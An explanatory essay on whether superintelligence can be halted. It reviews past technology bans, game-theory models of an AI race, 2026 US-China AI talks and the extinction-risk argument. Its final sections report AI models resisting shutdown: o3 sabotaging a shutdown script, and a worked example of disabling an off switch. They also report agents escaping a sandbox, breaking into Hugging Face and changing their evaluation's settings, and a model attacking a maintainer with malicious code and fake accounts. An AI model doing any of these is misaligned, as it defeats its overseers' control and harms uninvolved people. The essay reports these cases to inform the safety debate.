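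Heritable gene editing changes an embryo's DNA in a way that its descendants inherit. It has a larger market, because parents may want it to prevent disease. According to *Trust in Science*, when the editing tool CRISPR made it feasible, scientists followed the same steps as in the 1970s: informal talks, a published call for a ban, then a conference. The call came in 2015, and scientists heeded it for about three years. In November 2018, after a journalist found the trial's registration online, the Chinese scientist He Jiankui revealed that he had edited embryos that became twin girls. A Chinese court sentenced him to three years in prison. The norm against heritable editing survived, but in 2025 American start-ups were raising money to study embryo editing.

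The newest case is the mirror bacterium, which does not yet exist. Many biological molecules come in left-handed and right-handed forms, and natural life mostly uses only one form of each. A mirror bacterium would be made of the opposite forms. According to The Biologist's *Danger in the mirror*, it might spread widely because it would have no natural predators, and immune systems might fail to recognise it. Some biologists had wanted to build one, but 38 scientists warned against it in December 2024. Carnegie Endowment (2025) reports that leading scientists in China, the United States and Europe now agree with the warning, including several who used to work towards building one.

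The scientists behind the warning believe nobody is trying to make mirror bacteria. ECOticias reports that a UNESCO committee has recommended a global moratorium and that two American funders have refused to pay for the work. So far, compliance depends on funders and colleagues, though Nield (2026) reported in November, in *Scientists Fear 'Mirror Life' Could End Humanity*, that scientists may have a way to detect such organisms.

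Mirror life is the case closest to the extinction debate, since scientists acted on an argument about a catastrophe before anyone could cause it. But they have held back for only two years and have given up very little, because mirror bacteria seem to have few uses. Even so, Ireland (2026), in *'Mirror life is a very, very bad idea'*, found prevention harder than one might expect. Mirror-image molecules could make better medicines, so biologists have to decide how far along a useful line of research to stop. Anyone who wanted to allow useful AI but forbid superintelligence would face the same difficulty, with far more money at stake.

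### Supersonic airliners

In 1963 President John F. Kennedy committed the US government to helping pay for a supersonic airliner, partly because Britain and France were already developing Concorde. Boeing won the contract and airlines reserved more than 100 aircraft. Opponents objected to the cost, the noise and possible damage to the ozone layer. Congress cut off the money in March 1971, and Boeing did not carry on at its own expense. Two years later, the Federal Aviation Administration banned civil aircraft from flying faster than sound over American land.

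That ban was easy to enforce because people can hear a sonic boom for miles and only a few companies can build a large airliner. It stood for more than half a century, until President Trump ordered the agency in June 2025 to repeal it. No American supersonic airliner has entered service.

An American supersonic airliner would probably have lost money, so forgoing it took little restraint. But the case counts against the idea that a country must copy whatever its rivals build. Concorde carried passengers from 1976 to 2003, the Soviet Tu-144 carried them for less than a year, and neither recovered its development costs. The United States lost little by staying out. In Dafoe's account of how competition spreads technology, countries have to copy only what makes a rival richer or stronger, and they may have to wait to find out whether it does.

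### Biological and nuclear weapons

Several governments built biological weapons in the twentieth century. President Richard Nixon ended the American offensive programme in 1969, when the country already had a nuclear deterrent and officials doubted that biological weapons were reliable. The Biological Weapons Convention, which took effect in 1975, forbids states to develop, produce or stockpile them. Imperiale and Casadevall count 188 parties to the treaty and report no documented case of one state attacking another with a biological agent since it took effect. The treaty has no provisions for verification, partly because biological weapons programmes are hard to identify.

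The Soviet Union signed the treaty and then enlarged its programme. It hid much of the work inside Biopreparat, a nominally civilian organisation with tens of thousands of employees. In 1979 anthrax escaped from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. The authorities blamed contaminated meat. Western governments learned how large the programme was only after a senior scientist, Vladimir Pasechnik, defected in 1989. Boris Yeltsin, the Russian president, admitted to the programme in 1992.

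*From Slaves to Synths* (2026), a paper on superintelligence and the law, cites biological weapons and human cloning as examples of existing red lines. The Soviet Union violated the ban on biological weapons from the start, but the treaty had no inspectors, and a historian listing successful bans in 1985 might well have included it. American restraint lasted because American leaders thought they could do without the weapons. The unverified treaty seems to have worked best on governments that had already lost interest in them.

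Nuclear weapons are a mixed case. Nobody prevented their invention. In 1946 the United States proposed the Baruch Plan, which would have placed atomic energy under international control, but the Soviet Union rejected it. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025) reviews the lessons researchers have drawn from this failure, including that rivals will not regard a plan as fair if it locks in one country's lead.

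Efforts to limit the spread of nuclear weapons went better. Governments started or considered more than 30 weapons programmes and abandoned most of them. Inspectors track nuclear material under the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968, while satellites and spies watch for hidden plants. These checks have sometimes failed. Iraq concealed a weapons programme from inspectors until after the Gulf War of 1991, and North Korea left the treaty in 2003 and tested a bomb three years later.

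AI Impacts' *Muddling Along Is More Likely Than Dystopia* claims that regulators can prevent innovation much more easily than they can stop an existing technology from spreading. The opposite was true of the atomic bomb, though its inventors were working in secret during a world war. The claim is still plausible in general, because a first inventor, unlike a country copying an existing bomb, does not know that the technology can work.

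### How frontier AI compares

Campaigners tend to cite these histories together. Aguirre (2025), in *Keep the Future Human*, names nuclear technologies, space weapons and the bioengineering of humans among the things governments have limited. *Can a technology really be stopped?*, from If Anyone Builds It, includes the licensing of hairdressers in every American state, which has not stopped hairdressing. People have limited many technologies but have gone without far fewer, and why they were able to do so matters more than the number of examples. The ratings in this table are rough.

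| Technology | Expected profit | Military value | Visibility of the work | Capable builders | Agreement about the danger |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recombinant DNA, 1974 | High, but years away | Low at first | Low | Many laboratories | Wide, then faded |
| Human cloning | Low | Low | Low until a birth | Many laboratories | Wide |
| Heritable gene editing | Moderate | Low | Low until a birth | Many laboratories | Wide, but weakening |
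| Mirror life | Low | Low | Low | None yet | Nearly complete |
| Supersonic airliners | Doubtful | Low | Very high | A few companies | Divided |
| Biological weapons | None | Disputed | Low | Many states | Wide |
| Nuclear weapons | None | Very high | Fairly high | Few states at first | Wide about their use |
| Frontier AI | Very high | High | Mixed | Few, for now | Divided |

The strongest reason to expect restraint to be harder this time is that frontier AI is the only technology in the table with both a large expected profit and high military value. Korzekwa expects the builders of AI to keep more of the value they create than the builders of nuclear power plants could. Grace replies that people treat economic pressure as if it were unlimited. Alexander Fleming noticed in 1928 that a mould killed bacteria, yet nobody made a serious effort to turn it into a drug until 1939, although bacterial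 infections were killing about 300,000 Americans a year. This delay shows that demand alone does not always produce a technology promptly, but it is less relevant to AI, which already has money and researchers.

Inspectors could find large AI data centres much as they find nuclear enrichment plants, but they would find it harder to tell what happens inside. Barnett (2026) observes in *The Closing Window* that a few factories make virtually all high-end AI chips and that relatively few large data centres hold most of the world's AI computing power. Barnett works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which favours a halt, but the concentration of the industry is not in dispute. Korzekwa notes that a data centre training an AI model may look just like one updating a search engine. Biological weapons pose a similar problem, because a vaccine laboratory can resemble a weapons laboratory.

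Restraint is also easier at present because few developers can build advanced AI, but that may not last. Barnett cites estimates that better methods cut the computing needed for a given level of ability by a factor of 3 to 60 each year. If training a model takes 100,000 chips today, an equally capable model would need about 400 chips in five years at the slowest rate, or fewer than 30 in two years at the fastest. Governments would have to keep lowering any limit on the size of training runs unless they also restricted research into better methods.

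Restricting research means controlling knowledge and software, and past attempts to do so are discouraging. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft treaty, cites as a precedent the American export rules that classed encryption as a munition until 1996. The rules hampered companies, but by 1996 people around the world had been using PGP, a free encryption program, for five years. Training a frontier model takes far more than a copied program, so the comparison is more worrying for efforts to control finished models than for efforts to control the research that leads to them.

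Agreement about the danger may be the feature people can most influence. Korzekwa argues that scientists have unusual influence while a technology is young, because politicians and the public defer to them. A small number of scientists can also undo a taboo. Few researchers published on cooling the planet with aerosols until Paul Crutzen, an eminent atmospheric chemist, did so in 2006. Within about two years, the number of papers had risen more than twentyfold. AI is no longer young, and thousands of people have built careers on it. But superintelligence, like mirror life and unlike the atomic bomb, does not exist yet.

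The public tends to form its view of a technology after accidents. Opponents of nuclear power still cite the Fukushima disaster. Such accidents can strengthen a norm against a technology for decades, but only if people are still alive to react to the first one.

Several of these restraints partly failed, but the failures were survivable. A few gene-edited children were born, and nuclear weapons spread to nine states. Korzekwa notes that the harm from most past technologies grew with the number of units, whereas a single powerful AI system might endanger the whole world. If so, a ban on superintelligence that worked only as well as the controls on nuclear weapons would still fail.

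With AI, the stage at which governments step in also matters. South Africa dismantled its six nuclear bombs, and inspectors could check its records against the uranium that remained. But a trained model is a file that anyone can copy, and Barnett notes that a model trained on tens of thousands of chips may run on only a few. He concludes that governments would most likely have to prevent the training of catastrophically dangerous models, because a state that deleted one could not prove to its rivals that no copy was left.

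## The argument that a rival would build it anyway

A government could accept that the world can halt superintelligence and still refuse to be the first to stop, arguing that holding back is pointless or dangerous because a rival would build the technology first. Someone who makes this race argument has to show only that one particular competitor will not stop, not that nobody can stop AI.

In American politics the rival is nearly always China. After dismissing fears of extinction on 10 September 2026, Trump told reporters that he was worried about not winning, which he thought would leave the country "in a very bad position". He put the American lead over China at about a year, according to *Trump dismisses AI extinction fears as lab staff urge a slowdown* (Constantin, 2026). In 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, had already recommended a "Manhattan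 Project-like program" to reach artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI at least as capable as the best humans at every mental task. Marc Andreessen had also called Chinese dominance the "single greatest risk of AI" (quoted in *Against racing to AGI*, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025).

Holding back is pointless if the rival will build superintelligence just as soon anyway, and dangerous if the rival would then dominate everyone else. To dominate, the rival would have to control what it had built. A superintelligence that escaped control would be of no use to the country that built it, whether that was China or the United States. So people who expect superintelligence to escape control have little reason to care who builds it first, unless they think one country is much more likely than the other to keep control.

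Trump's estimate of the lead also fits poorly with his hurry, since a country that is a year ahead could spend several months on safety and still be ahead. In 2024, Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, gave this as a reason to race, writing that the United States could "cash in" part of a healthy lead to get safety right. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung object in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) that he assumed the government would want to use its lead this way, and they see little sign that the Trump administration does.

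### What companies say about one another

In May 2015 Altman wrote to Musk that it was almost certainly impossible to stop humanity from developing AI, and that "if it's going to happen anyway", it would be good for someone other than Google to do it first. The email became public through Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI, which the two men helped to found that December. In 2021 Dario Amodei and other former OpenAI employees founded Anthropic. Musk signed the pause letter in March 2023 and announced his own AI company, xAI, that July.

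Anthropic thinks AI may be one of the most dangerous technologies in history, but builds it anyway. It calls this a calculated bet that if powerful AI is coming regardless, the world is better off with safety-minded developers at the frontier than with only those who care less about safety. The bet succeeds if making other companies more careful, or displacing more dangerous models, outweighs the competitive pressure Anthropic adds. This is very hard to check because nobody can observe what the industry would have been like without Anthropic. Constantin reports that Jacob Coxon, a researcher who resigned from the company in September 2026, accused it and OpenAI of "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence and gambling with our lives".

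Any company that thinks it is more careful than its rivals can make Anthropic's argument, and they cannot all be right. Each new company also gives the others another rival to cite.

Unlike rival countries, companies in the same country are subject to a government that can bind them all at once. If a company would like to slow down but fears its competitors, a rule that applies to all of them removes that fear. The race argument, when made about rival companies, is therefore a reason for regulation, at least within one country. Some companies nevertheless argue against regulation by citing competition with China. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum cite OpenAI, which warned that restrictions on using copyrighted material would hurt America's chances. Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, wrote in August 2026 of the need for "actions that accelerate American innovation and slow geopolitical rivals".

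### A game with two countries

Whether a country does best by racing depends on what it stands to win and how much danger the race creates. A small example with invented numbers shows how.

Two countries each choose to race towards superintelligence or to hold back. If one races alone, it gains 10 and the other loses 10. If both race, neither gets ahead and both get 0. If both hold back, each gets 4, from trade and from money it can spend on other things. Racing may also cause a catastrophe in which each country loses 100, whichever country's AI causes it. The probability of catastrophe is *s* if one country races and *r* if both do, which lowers each country's expected payoff by 100*s* or 100*r*.

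| One country's result | *s* = 2%, *r* = 2% | *s* = 10%, *r* = 15% | *s* = 10%, *r* = 25% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both hold | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| It races, the rival holds | 10 − 2 = 8 | 10 − 10 = 0 | 10 − 10 = 0 |
| It holds, the rival races | −10 − 2 = −12 | −10 − 10 = −20 | −10 − 10 = −20 |
| Both race | 0 − 2 = −2 | 0 − 15 = −15 | 0 − 25 = −25 |

When the risk is 2%, each country does better by racing, whatever its rival does. If the rival holds, racing brings 8 and holding brings 4; if the rival races, racing brings −2 and holding brings −12. Both countries therefore race and end up with −2 each, though each would have had 4 if both had held. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma, and it is usually what people mean when they say a race cannot be avoided.

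With risks of 10% and 15%, each country does best by copying the other. If its rival holds back, a country gets 4 by holding back too and 0 by racing. If its rival races, it gets −15 by racing and −20 by holding back. Mutual restraint is now stable because neither side gains by breaking it, but a mutual race is stable for the same reason. Which one happens depends on what each side expects the other to do.

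With risks of 10% and 25%, holding is always better. It scores 4 rather than 0 against a rival that holds, and −20 rather than −25 against a rival that races. A country that holds still suffers badly if its rival races, but it would suffer more if it raced too.

If its rival holds, a country should also hold when 4 > 10 − 100*s*, which means *s* is above 6%. If its rival races, it should hold when −10 − 100*s* > −100*r*, which means the second racer adds more than 10 percentage points of risk. So if a rival would build it anyway, the case for holding depends on how much danger a second racer adds, not on how dangerous the technology is overall. If superintelligence is just as likely to kill everyone with one country racing as with two, a country gains no safety by staying out.

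The rivalry and the prizes are the same in all three columns. Only the risk changes, and the outcome goes from a certain race to no race, so rivalry alone does not make a race inevitable. Leaders act on the risk they believe in, and they may be wrong. If the third column is correct but both governments believe the first, both will race and expect −2, when the real figure is −25. The size of the catastrophe matters as much as its probability. If it meant a loss of 1,000 instead of 100, the thresholds would fall to 0.6% and one percentage point, and even a 2% risk would lead a country to hold as long as its rival did.

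### How much safety racers give up

In this example a country can only race or hold, but in *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) each team decides how many precautions to drop, which sets its safety level between 0 and 1. The team with the highest score, calculated as capability minus safety level, builds AI first. Its AI succeeds with a probability equal to the team's safety level, and otherwise causes a disaster.

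Suppose no team knows its own capability or any other team's. If a team lowers its safety level *s* by a tiny amount, its chance of winning rises by that amount divided by *μ*, the range of possible capabilities. Winning instead of losing is worth *s* times *e*, where *e* is enmity, or how much the team minds a rival's success. But with *n* teams, it would have won anyway one time in *n*, and then lowering safety only adds danger. Teams stop lowering safety when the expected gain equals the expected loss, at *s* = *μ*/(*en*), or at full safety if that value is more than 1.

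With two teams, full enmity and *μ* = 1, each team drops half its precautions and the chance of disaster is 50%. With five teams it is 80%, which weakens the case for joining the race to make it safer. If two teams mind losing only half as much, they keep every precaution and the risk disappears. If two fully hostile teams know their own capabilities, the chance of disaster rises from 50% to 67%, because a team that knows it is weak takes more risks.

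Armstrong and colleagues assume that every team builds AI and chooses only how carefully to do it. Their model can therefore show how a race becomes dangerous, but not whether countries must race. They also assume that a disaster is never worse than the victory of a hated rival, which is strange if the disaster kills everyone, including the team that caused it.

### Prisoner's dilemma or trust dilemma

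Later authors dropped those assumptions and mostly ended up in the middle column of the table. In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2025) accept the premise of race advocates that superintelligence would give the first country to build it a decisive military advantage, even over a nuclear power. They argue that China would then have reason to attack American data centres before the work was finished. A system able to defeat a superpower's armed forces would also be a mortal threat to its makers if they lost control of it. The few people in charge of it would hold the same advantage over their fellow citizens, so a race to protect democracy might end it. They conclude that each country would prefer mutual restraint and would race only if it expected the other to, which they call a trust dilemma.

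One of their examples shows how a cautious government might still race. In it, the United States thinks it has a 10% chance of losing control of superintelligence if it builds it, and that there is a 20% chance China will build it if the United States does not. It regards extinction and Chinese domination as equally bad, so it prefers the 10% risk. The result depends heavily on that last assumption. Suppose that China would also have a 10% chance of losing control, that extinction is *X* times as bad as domination, and that winning brings no other benefit. Measured in units of the harm from domination, the expected harm is 0.1*X* from racing and 0.2 × (0.1*X* + 0.9) from holding back. On these numbers, holding back is better if *X* is above 2.25, so someone who thinks the death of every American is more than about twice as bad as living under Chinese domination should hold back.

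The argument in *The Manhattan Trap* works only against people who believe in a decisive advantage. Katzke and Futerman themselves say the main view in Washington is milder, that the US should stay ahead of China in technology generally. A politician who holds that view expects a somewhat stronger economy and army, not a victory that would provoke a war.

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum question whether the leader would gain a decisive advantage. Spies could probably steal a leading model, because AI companies have reached only about level two or three on a five-level scale of security, and a rival slightly behind might be able to defend itself with slightly weaker AI. They begin with a prisoner's dilemma in which a country gets 4 for racing alone, 3 if both hold back, 2 if both race and 0 for holding back alone. They lower the payoff when both race to 1 because of the dangers, lower the payoff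 for racing alone to 3 because the advantage is doubtful, and raise the payoff when both hold back to 5 because countries that cooperate could also make AI safer. These changes produce a trust dilemma, in which each country does best to hold back if the other does too.

The authors say that only the order of these numbers matters, but they chose the order too. The last step is the most questionable because it assumes that restraint would bring the benefits of successful cooperation, and sceptics doubt that cooperation would succeed. The authors also take no position on what a country should do if its rival is certain to race, as many politicians believe China is. They answer that no rival is certain to race, and that a country which races makes its rival more likely to do the same, which would make the race argument another partly self-fulfilling prediction.

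### When a pause serves self-interest

*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* by Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026) has the most detailed of these models. Two countries each choose to race or pause, and one may be ahead of the other. If there is no catastrophe, the winner gets 1 and the loser gets less, down to 0 if the winner takes everything. A catastrophe harms each country by *C*, which can be more than 1. Racing carries a 15% risk of catastrophe, and pausing carries none.

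A country that races while an equally capable rival pauses wins 82% of the time, if the winner takes everything and there is little uncertainty about the technology. Under those conditions, the model's formulas give these thresholds:

- If *C* is below about 1.6, both countries race.
- If *C* is between 1.6 and 8.9, each does best by copying the other.
- If *C* is above 8.9, each pauses whatever the other does.

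When it is less clear what building superintelligence requires, the thresholds can fall to about 0.8 and 2.2, because sprinting is no longer a reliable way to win. If one country is well ahead, a fourth outcome is also possible, in which the leader pauses and the laggard races to try to overtake it.

The model doesn't settle the matter, even though extinction is surely more than nine times as bad as winning is good. The 15% comes from surveys that asked about various bad outcomes, and the authors put typical estimates for extinction itself at around 5%. A country that "pauses" in this model may also still build superintelligence, and it does so with no risk. Finally, the formulas tie speed to danger, so a country that expects little risk from racing also expects to gain little speed. The model therefore can't represent the views of the many advocates of a race who expect a lot of speed and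 little risk.

Roussel and colleagues admit there seems to be little room for a moratorium at present, but they think the room is growing because governments increasingly perceive the danger. Most of their evidence for this comes from 2023 and 2024, before the Paris summit and Trump's return to office. They also list simplifications that could matter, such as ignoring elections and treating the race as a single decision.

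These papers are not independent of one another. Leonard Dung, a philosopher at Ruhr University Bochum, is an author of three of them, and two of the seven authors of the May 2026 paper are affiliated with the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for a prohibition. These ties do not affect the algebra, but they make the papers' agreement on which assumptions are reasonable weaker evidence than independent agreement would be.

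### War as a reason not to race

In the third of these papers that Dung co-wrote, published in October 2026, Rendall and colleagues argue without formulas that by racing, the United States would risk losing the race, starting a war and losing control of AI. The risk of losing the race is a weak objection, because a country that stays out is even less likely to win. It counts against racing only if the American effort provokes a Chinese one that would not otherwise have happened.

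The risk of war is harder to dismiss. Governments cannot count AI capabilities as they count missiles, so both sides might believe they were ahead, or each might fear that the other was about to make its nuclear weapons useless. Much of the world's supply of advanced chips comes from Taiwan, which China claims. Yet Rendall and his co-authors also argue that leaders may regard superintelligence as science fiction, and that it is hard to imagine one nuclear power attacking another over work that looks harmless.

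Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang have proposed using this fear to keep the peace. Under what they call mutual assured AI malfunction, each country would threaten to sabotage any rival project that came close to superintelligence, by cyberattack if possible and by missile as a last resort. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum think this might gain time. But it works only if leaders on both sides already believe in the danger. And if AI companies became good at resisting cyberattacks, countries could carry out the threat only with missiles.

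### Is China racing?

The models describe two countries heading for the same goal, but it is not clear that the United States and China are doing this. The United States has far more computing power. In a 2025 survey of large AI computing clusters, the research group Epoch AI found about 75% of the capacity in the United States and 15% in China. Scott Bessent, the US Treasury secretary, said in November 2026 that China was "probably many years behind" in making its own chips, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). The best chip that China could buy under licence was Nvidia's H200, which Bessent described as second-tier, and Chinese companies were ordering few of them. However, Trump's estimate of a one-year lead suggests that the gap between the two countries' AI models is much smaller than the gap between their chips.

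In the model by Roussel and colleagues, when one country has a big lead, it is mainly the other that has a reason to race. Suppose the United States would win 90% of the time if both countries behaved alike. It should then pause, even if China races, once a catastrophe would be about as bad as a win would be good. China should race, even if the United States pauses, until a catastrophe would be 3.7 times as bad as a win would be good. Yet American politicians use the argument that a rival would build it anyway, although their country is ahead. The model has only one round, so its result applies only to a pause short enough to preserve the lead. A long pause would give China time to catch up.

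China's stated policy is ambitious but not obviously aimed at superintelligence. In 2017 its government set a goal of making China the world's main centre of AI innovation by 2030. Its "AI Plus" plan of August 2025 is mostly about spreading AI through industry and public services. The researcher Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, whom Rendall and colleagues quote, concludes that the story of a Chinese race to superintelligence is "almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated actors". One exception is Eddie Wu, chief executive of the Chinese company Alibaba, who has announced a plan to reach superintelligence, with more than $53 billion of investment.

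Public statements are also weak evidence about a secret programme, as the Soviet Union's biological weapons showed. And a country that is behind has a selfish reason to call for restraint, because a halt would stop its rival from pulling further ahead. But nobody has shown that China is in an all-out race, so "they would build it anyway" is a guess about how China would respond to an offer the United States has not made.

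### Could each side check on the other?

An agreement would need some means of verification, but how reliable it had to be would depend on the payoffs. In the middle column of the table, let *p* be the probability that the rival is holding. Holding is worth 4*p* − 20(1 − *p*) and racing is worth −15(1 − *p*), so a country should hold if *p* is above 5/9, about 56%. Katzke and Futerman argue that verification could be "far from perfect". In their own illustration, mutual restraint is worth 10, a mutual race 1, racing alone 2 and holding alone 0, so a country should hold if it is more than about 11% confident that its rival is holding. Both thresholds come from invented payoffs, but neither is close to certainty.

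Inspection could help even in the prisoner's dilemma of the first column. Suppose a country that cheats is caught at once with probability *d*, and its rival then starts racing too. Cheating is worth 8(1 − *d*) − 2*d*, or 8 − 10*d*, while restraint is worth 4, so cheating is worse than restraint once the chance of detection is above 40%. This assumes the rival finds out early enough to catch up. If a secret project could win within weeks, discovering it a few months later would not help.

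Past attempts at arms control have often failed for a different reason. The political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman, whose work Katzke and Futerman use, found that inspectors who see enough to confirm that a country is complying may also see enough to threaten its security. The problem is worst for technologies, such as AI in general, that are used throughout a country and whose military and civilian uses look alike. Katzke and Futerman think a superintelligence project would be different, because it would stand apart from the rest of the economy and need enormous data centres that satellites could see. Whistleblowers, outside auditors and controls built into chips could add to what satellites show.

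The claim that a superintelligence project would be easy to distinguish from commercial AI now looks doubtful. The companies closest to superintelligence sell their frontier models to the public and train the next ones in the same kind of data centre. Inspectors would therefore have to look inside the data centres, where companies and armies have the most to hide. Satellites will also reveal less as training requires fewer chips, so verification is most practical now. Rendall and colleagues put more hope in joint safety research and in giving away the results, which a government can do without trusting its rival. The United States did something similar when it told the Soviet Union about locks that prevent the unauthorised use of nuclear weapons.

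### What Trump and Xi agreed in autumn 2026

Trump and Xi Jinping, China's president, met in Beijing in May 2026, in Washington in September and in Shenzhen in November. The three-day September summit produced no major breakthroughs, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026), but it set up a regular dialogue on AI's risks and benefits and a channel for communicating about AI incidents. The next exchange in the dialogue was due by November.

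The White House named the first of these the Super Intelligence Dialogue. Trump dislikes the term "artificial intelligence" and uses "super intelligence" for AI of every kind. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) reports that the Chinese government's version of the same text uses "AI Dialogue". The two governments did not agree to discuss a ban on superintelligence in the campaigners' sense of the word.

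On 19 November in Shenzhen, Donald Trump and Xi Jinping agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI. This goes further than Joe Biden and Xi's 2024 statement, which covered only the decision to use nuclear weapons. BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) also reports an agreement on minimum safety guardrails. That same day, Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026) described them as far apart on international rules.

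The competition continued throughout. Three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the US Commerce Department further restricted China's access to advanced chips, including chips that Chinese companies rent in other countries. AsiaOne reports that Bessent told CNBC the military agreement had "nothing to do with competition" and that American laboratories needed to keep their lead.

These contacts show that the two governments can agree on something about AI while they compete, but not yet that either would give up an advantage. An incident channel might stop a crisis from turning into a war, and keeping humans in charge of major military operations is a small concession while commanders do not trust AI to act alone. Neither measure limits what anyone may train, so neither shows whether China would hold back if the United States did. Trump and Xi are due to meet again in mid-December, at the G20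 summit in Miami.

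## The case for extinction risk and the reasons given for not fearing it

In the models of a race, each country's best choice depended on how likely a catastrophe was and how much harm it would do, and the modellers supplied those numbers as assumptions. People who think that AI really could kill everyone usually argue for it in four steps:

1. Companies will build AI systems that are more capable than people at nearly every mental task.
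2. Training does not reliably give such systems the goals that their developers intend.
3. A system with the wrong goals would have reasons to resist correction.
4. It would also have the means to do harm on a scale that nobody survived.

Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues make much the same argument in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025). They distinguish it from another route to extinction, in which people cause the disaster by accident or by misusing AI, for instance to design a pathogen. Misuse requires neither superintelligence nor a system with its own goals, so reassurances about machines' goals don't address it.

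### The evidence for each step

By late 2026 AI systems outperformed most people at many mental tasks, including some research mathematics, but no system did so at nearly all of them. People who expect one to do so soon rely partly on the trend and partly on a feedback loop that the mathematician I. J. Good described in 1965. A machine cleverer than people could design a still cleverer one, leading to what Good called an "intelligence explosion". Bengio adds in *Reasoning through arguments against taking AI safety seriously* that an AI would only have to match the best humans at AI research to start this loop, because its owner could run hundreds of thousands of copies at once.

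*Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a July statement by 1,171 employees of frontier AI companies, says that the leading companies believe they could be close to automating AI research. But *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) warns that AI helping with research is not yet evidence of a sustained process in which AI systems devise, test and carry out successive improvements with little human direction.

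The claim about goals has the best evidence. Engineers choose how a neural network learns, train it and test the result, rather than writing its behaviour line by line, so they can miss whatever their tests do not bring out. Bengio compares the difficulty to writing a law. Suppose developers give a system a main goal and a safety rule. The rule works if the goal is easy to achieve within it, but if the goal is hard, the search for a solution tends to turn up readings of the rule that respect its wording and defeat its purpose, much as a company's lawyers find loopholes. Researchers have documented many such loopholes in existing systems, but it is an inference that the problem will still be unsolved when superintelligence arrives.

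The claim about resistance relies on instrumental convergence, the idea that some intermediate goals, such as staying in operation and acquiring resources, help with almost any final goal. Suppose a system would finish its task 90% of the time if left alone, and there is a 20% chance that someone will turn it off first. It succeeds 72% of the time (0.8 × 0.9) if it leaves the off switch alone, and 90% of the time if it disables the switch. The system therefore has a reason to disable the switch even if it does not fear death. The result changes if the system also gives enough weight to obeying people, so the claim about resistance depends on the claim that training does not reliably instil that weight.

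There is some evidence of such behaviour in artificial settings. In tests published in 2025 by the nonprofit Palisade Research, OpenAI's o3 model sometimes sabotaged a script meant to shut it down, in some runs even after it was told to allow the shutdown.

The claim about means has the least evidence. Swoboda and colleagues cite an experiment in which researchers easily repurposed a drug-design AI to generate thousands of potential chemical weapons. But those weapons would still have to be made and stockpiled, and extinction is much harder to cause than mass death. A pandemic that killed 99% of people would leave about 80 million alive. An AI trying to kill everyone would have to find all the survivors, and afterwards it would have to keep its own power stations running, unless it did not need to outlast us. Those who accept the claim mostly do not point to a known method. They argue that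 something much better than people at planning, persuasion and science would find one, just as a strong chess player will beat a weak one with moves that nobody can predict. This seems reasonable to me for a contest between minds, but we do not know how far intelligence alone can overcome physical obstacles.

### The break-in at Hugging Face and the British test

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing the hacking skills of its AI agents, systems that carry out long tasks by themselves. The agents got out of their test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. OpenAI then paused parts of its frontier-model development, according to Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026).

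After an investigation, METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, reported in August that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had exchanged messages on an unauthorised board. About 700 of them joined the attack. They seem to have been trying mainly to learn how the test was scored, rather than to steal the answers. OpenAI has said that five agents also ran commands on its research computers and changed the evaluation's settings.

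The break-in is good evidence that training had not given these agents the goals OpenAI intended. It also fits the idea of instrumental convergence, since a narrow aim led hundreds of agents to attack a company that had nothing to do with the test. The agents also interfered with the people judging them by changing the evaluation's settings. But METR's findings do not show that the agents were trying to hurt anyone or to survive a shutdown, or that they could have carried on for long without OpenAI's computers. OpenAI had also given them a hacking task.

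The other incident happened the same month, during a test by the UK AI Security Institute, a government body. Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure its maintainer. The institute said no harm resulted. It later replayed the scenario and told the model that the target was a real person unconnected to the test, but the model attacked just as often. When asked separately, the model often said that such an attack would be harmful.

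That gap between what a model says and what it does matters because some people expect a very intelligent system to be safe once it understands human values. Swoboda and colleagues quote Melanie Mitchell, a computer scientist at the Santa Fe Institute, who does not believe a superintelligence would fail to care that killing people is wrong. But in the British test, a model could state the right judgement and still act against it.

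The test is weaker evidence about products on sale, because the institute had switched off the model's safeguards against cyberattacks and left its internet access on. Newer Claude models attacked less often in the replay, but their outputs also mentioned more often that they were being tested, so part of the improvement may come from recognising tests.

Neither incident came close to killing anyone. Common Dreams reports that Anthropic researcher Evan Hubinger thinks the risk from present models is low but puts the chance that AI wipes out humanity within a decade above 10%. Someone can therefore take the incidents seriously and still think the danger comes entirely from systems nobody has built.

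### What experts estimate

In the most recent survey, AI researchers were asked about policy instead of probability, and more than half favoured slowing or stopping frontier AI development (Sandle, 2026, *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk*). A researcher might favour this because of unemployment or cyberattacks, so the result does not show how many expect extinction.

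Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* reports a survey from May and June 2026. The institute asked a panel of AI experts how likely AI was to cause a catastrophe that killed more than 10% of the world's population within five years. The median answers depended heavily on how fast AI improves before 2030:

| Catastrophe by | Slow progress | Rapid progress |
|---|---|---|
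| 2030 | 0.08% | 1% |
| 2050 | 1% | 5% |
| 2100 | 2% | 10% |

In the slow scenario, AI is no more than a capable assistant. In the rapid one, it matches or surpasses the best humans at mental and physical tasks. The probability of extinction must be lower than these figures, since a catastrophe could kill a tenth of humanity and leave the rest alive. The same experts gave a 62% chance that by 2050 AI would cause an event that killed at least 50 people or did $100 billion of damage.

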